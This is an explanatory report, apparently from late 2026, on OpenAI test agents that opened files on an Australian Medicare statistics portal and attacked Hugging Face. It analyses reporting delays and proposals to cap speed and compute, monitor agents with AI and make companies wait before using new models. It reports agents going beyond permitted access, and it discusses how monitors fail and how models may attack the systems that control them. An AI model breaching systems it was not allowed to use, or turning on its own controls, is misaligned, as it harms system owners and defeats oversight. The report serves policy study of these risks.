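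The second incident began on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending opened files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that government systems failed to detect this, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal.

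Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, says staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They told the national signals intelligence agency, which handles cyber security, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the prime minister's office learned of the breach only the weekend before he announced it.

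| What took time | Dates | Delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking the first warning to a serious attack | 26 May to 20 July | 55 days | The leaders in charge did not grasp the significance of the early signs |
| Tracing the Hugging Face attack | 11 to 20 July | 9 days | Missing monitoring |
| Stopping the agents after the last alarm | 19 July | 5.6 hours | Slow response |
| Discovering the Medicare access | 18 June to mid-August | About 8 weeks | Missing monitoring |
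| Telling the government | Mid-August to 10 September | About 4 weeks | OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first |
| Asking OpenAI for details | 10 to 22 September | 12 days | Slow organisation |

Machine speed explains almost none of these delays. If a human intruder had opened the same Medicare files, the government's systems would probably have missed that too, and the email would have sat in the inbox just as long. OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Better monitoring and quicker reporting could have cut most of the 84 days between the access and the email, so the Medicare case is weak evidence that people cannot respond in time.

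The faster a digital mind runs, the more it can do during a delay. A mind that worked without a break for 84 days would have 2.3 subjective years at s = 10 (ten times human speed) and 230 at s = 1,000. Organisations could tolerate slow reporting when intruders were human, but it would be much more dangerous with faster intruders.

### Limits on speed and computing power

The most direct remedy is to limit how fast the agents run. If agents that controlled money or machinery ran no faster than people, supervisors could follow what they did and interrupt them. But a cap on speed does not limit the number of agents, and ten thousand agents at human speed could still do far more than their supervisors could check. Companies also have a reason to resist a cap, because customers pay extra for fast services such as OpenAI's Ultrafast mode.

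A government could enforce a speed cap on emulations more easily than on AI models. The power a fast emulation needs would be hard to hide, whereas an inspector could not tell from outside a building how fast an AI model was running.

Limiting computing power would restrict the number of copies as well as their speed, and slow the training of new models. Critics usually object that other countries would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from those companies. It concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by limiting computing, but probably not all of it, partly because each step in ability takes several times more computing than the last.

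For the same reason, a mild limit on computing power would hardly slow AI down. If a company's computing power was going to grow fourfold a year, holding it to half the planned amount would delay the company by only six months. To gain years, a government would have to impose a much stricter limit and keep it in place.

Anthropic's commitments don't cap running speed or computing power, and neither does the accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. A system could stay within such a limit and still run very fast.

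### Monitoring at machine speed

AI systems could watch other AI systems and stop them within seconds. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a freely available Chinese AI model. OpenAI says that the monitoring in its commercial products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the agents in the test ran without it.

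Monitors make mistakes, however. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000 false alarms would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time staff, who may grow careless about real alarms. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, it may share that model's faults. OpenAI's report also advises defenders to expect models to attack the systems that control them.

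Emulated guards could run as fast as the emulations they watched, and people might trust a guard whose human original they had known. But each guard would use as much power as any other emulation running at the same speed, and it might come to sympathise more with the emulations than with the slower humans who employed it.

On 27 June, OpenAI's tool raised the alarm and staff chose to let the test continue, so a faster monitor would not have helped. An automatic rule like the trading halts would have stopped the test first and left people to investigate afterwards. Unnecessary stops would do little harm in a test, but they could be dangerous if the agent was running a hospital or a power grid.

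Companies have promised better monitoring but have not finished putting it in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies in the White House accord agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

### Waiting periods and agreed slowdowns

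Other proposals would slow the development of more capable models, which would give people more time to prepare but would not slow an attack by an existing model. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories. They warned that automated research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow progress, which they said did not yet exist.

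Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he thinks researchers can learn much from today's models.

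On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would include a speed limit on self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He mainly suggests that a company that trains a new leading model be required to wait before using it to improve the abilities of future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The newspaper also reports that METR found AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, which makes the question of whether people could respond in time more urgent.

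A compulsory wait would stop self-improvement cycles from getting ever shorter. But 14 days is much shorter than the eight weeks OpenAI took to discover the Medicare access. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, but the real gain would be smaller because the company could keep using its older models for research during each wait.

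Outsiders would also find the voluntary rule hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the rule exempts safety work, that Anthropic decides which research qualifies, and that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule. It accepts that there was probably some delay, since Anthropic also mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check such claims, and METR's staff have begun this work at Anthropic. But Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

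In early December 2026, the longer waiting period was still a proposal. Amodei rejects a complete pause because he thinks that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that AI has great benefits and people can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He believes making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, not one or two. If he is right, the United States could not gain enough time by slowing down on its own, since even ChinaTalk's larger estimate of the US lead is only about 14 months.
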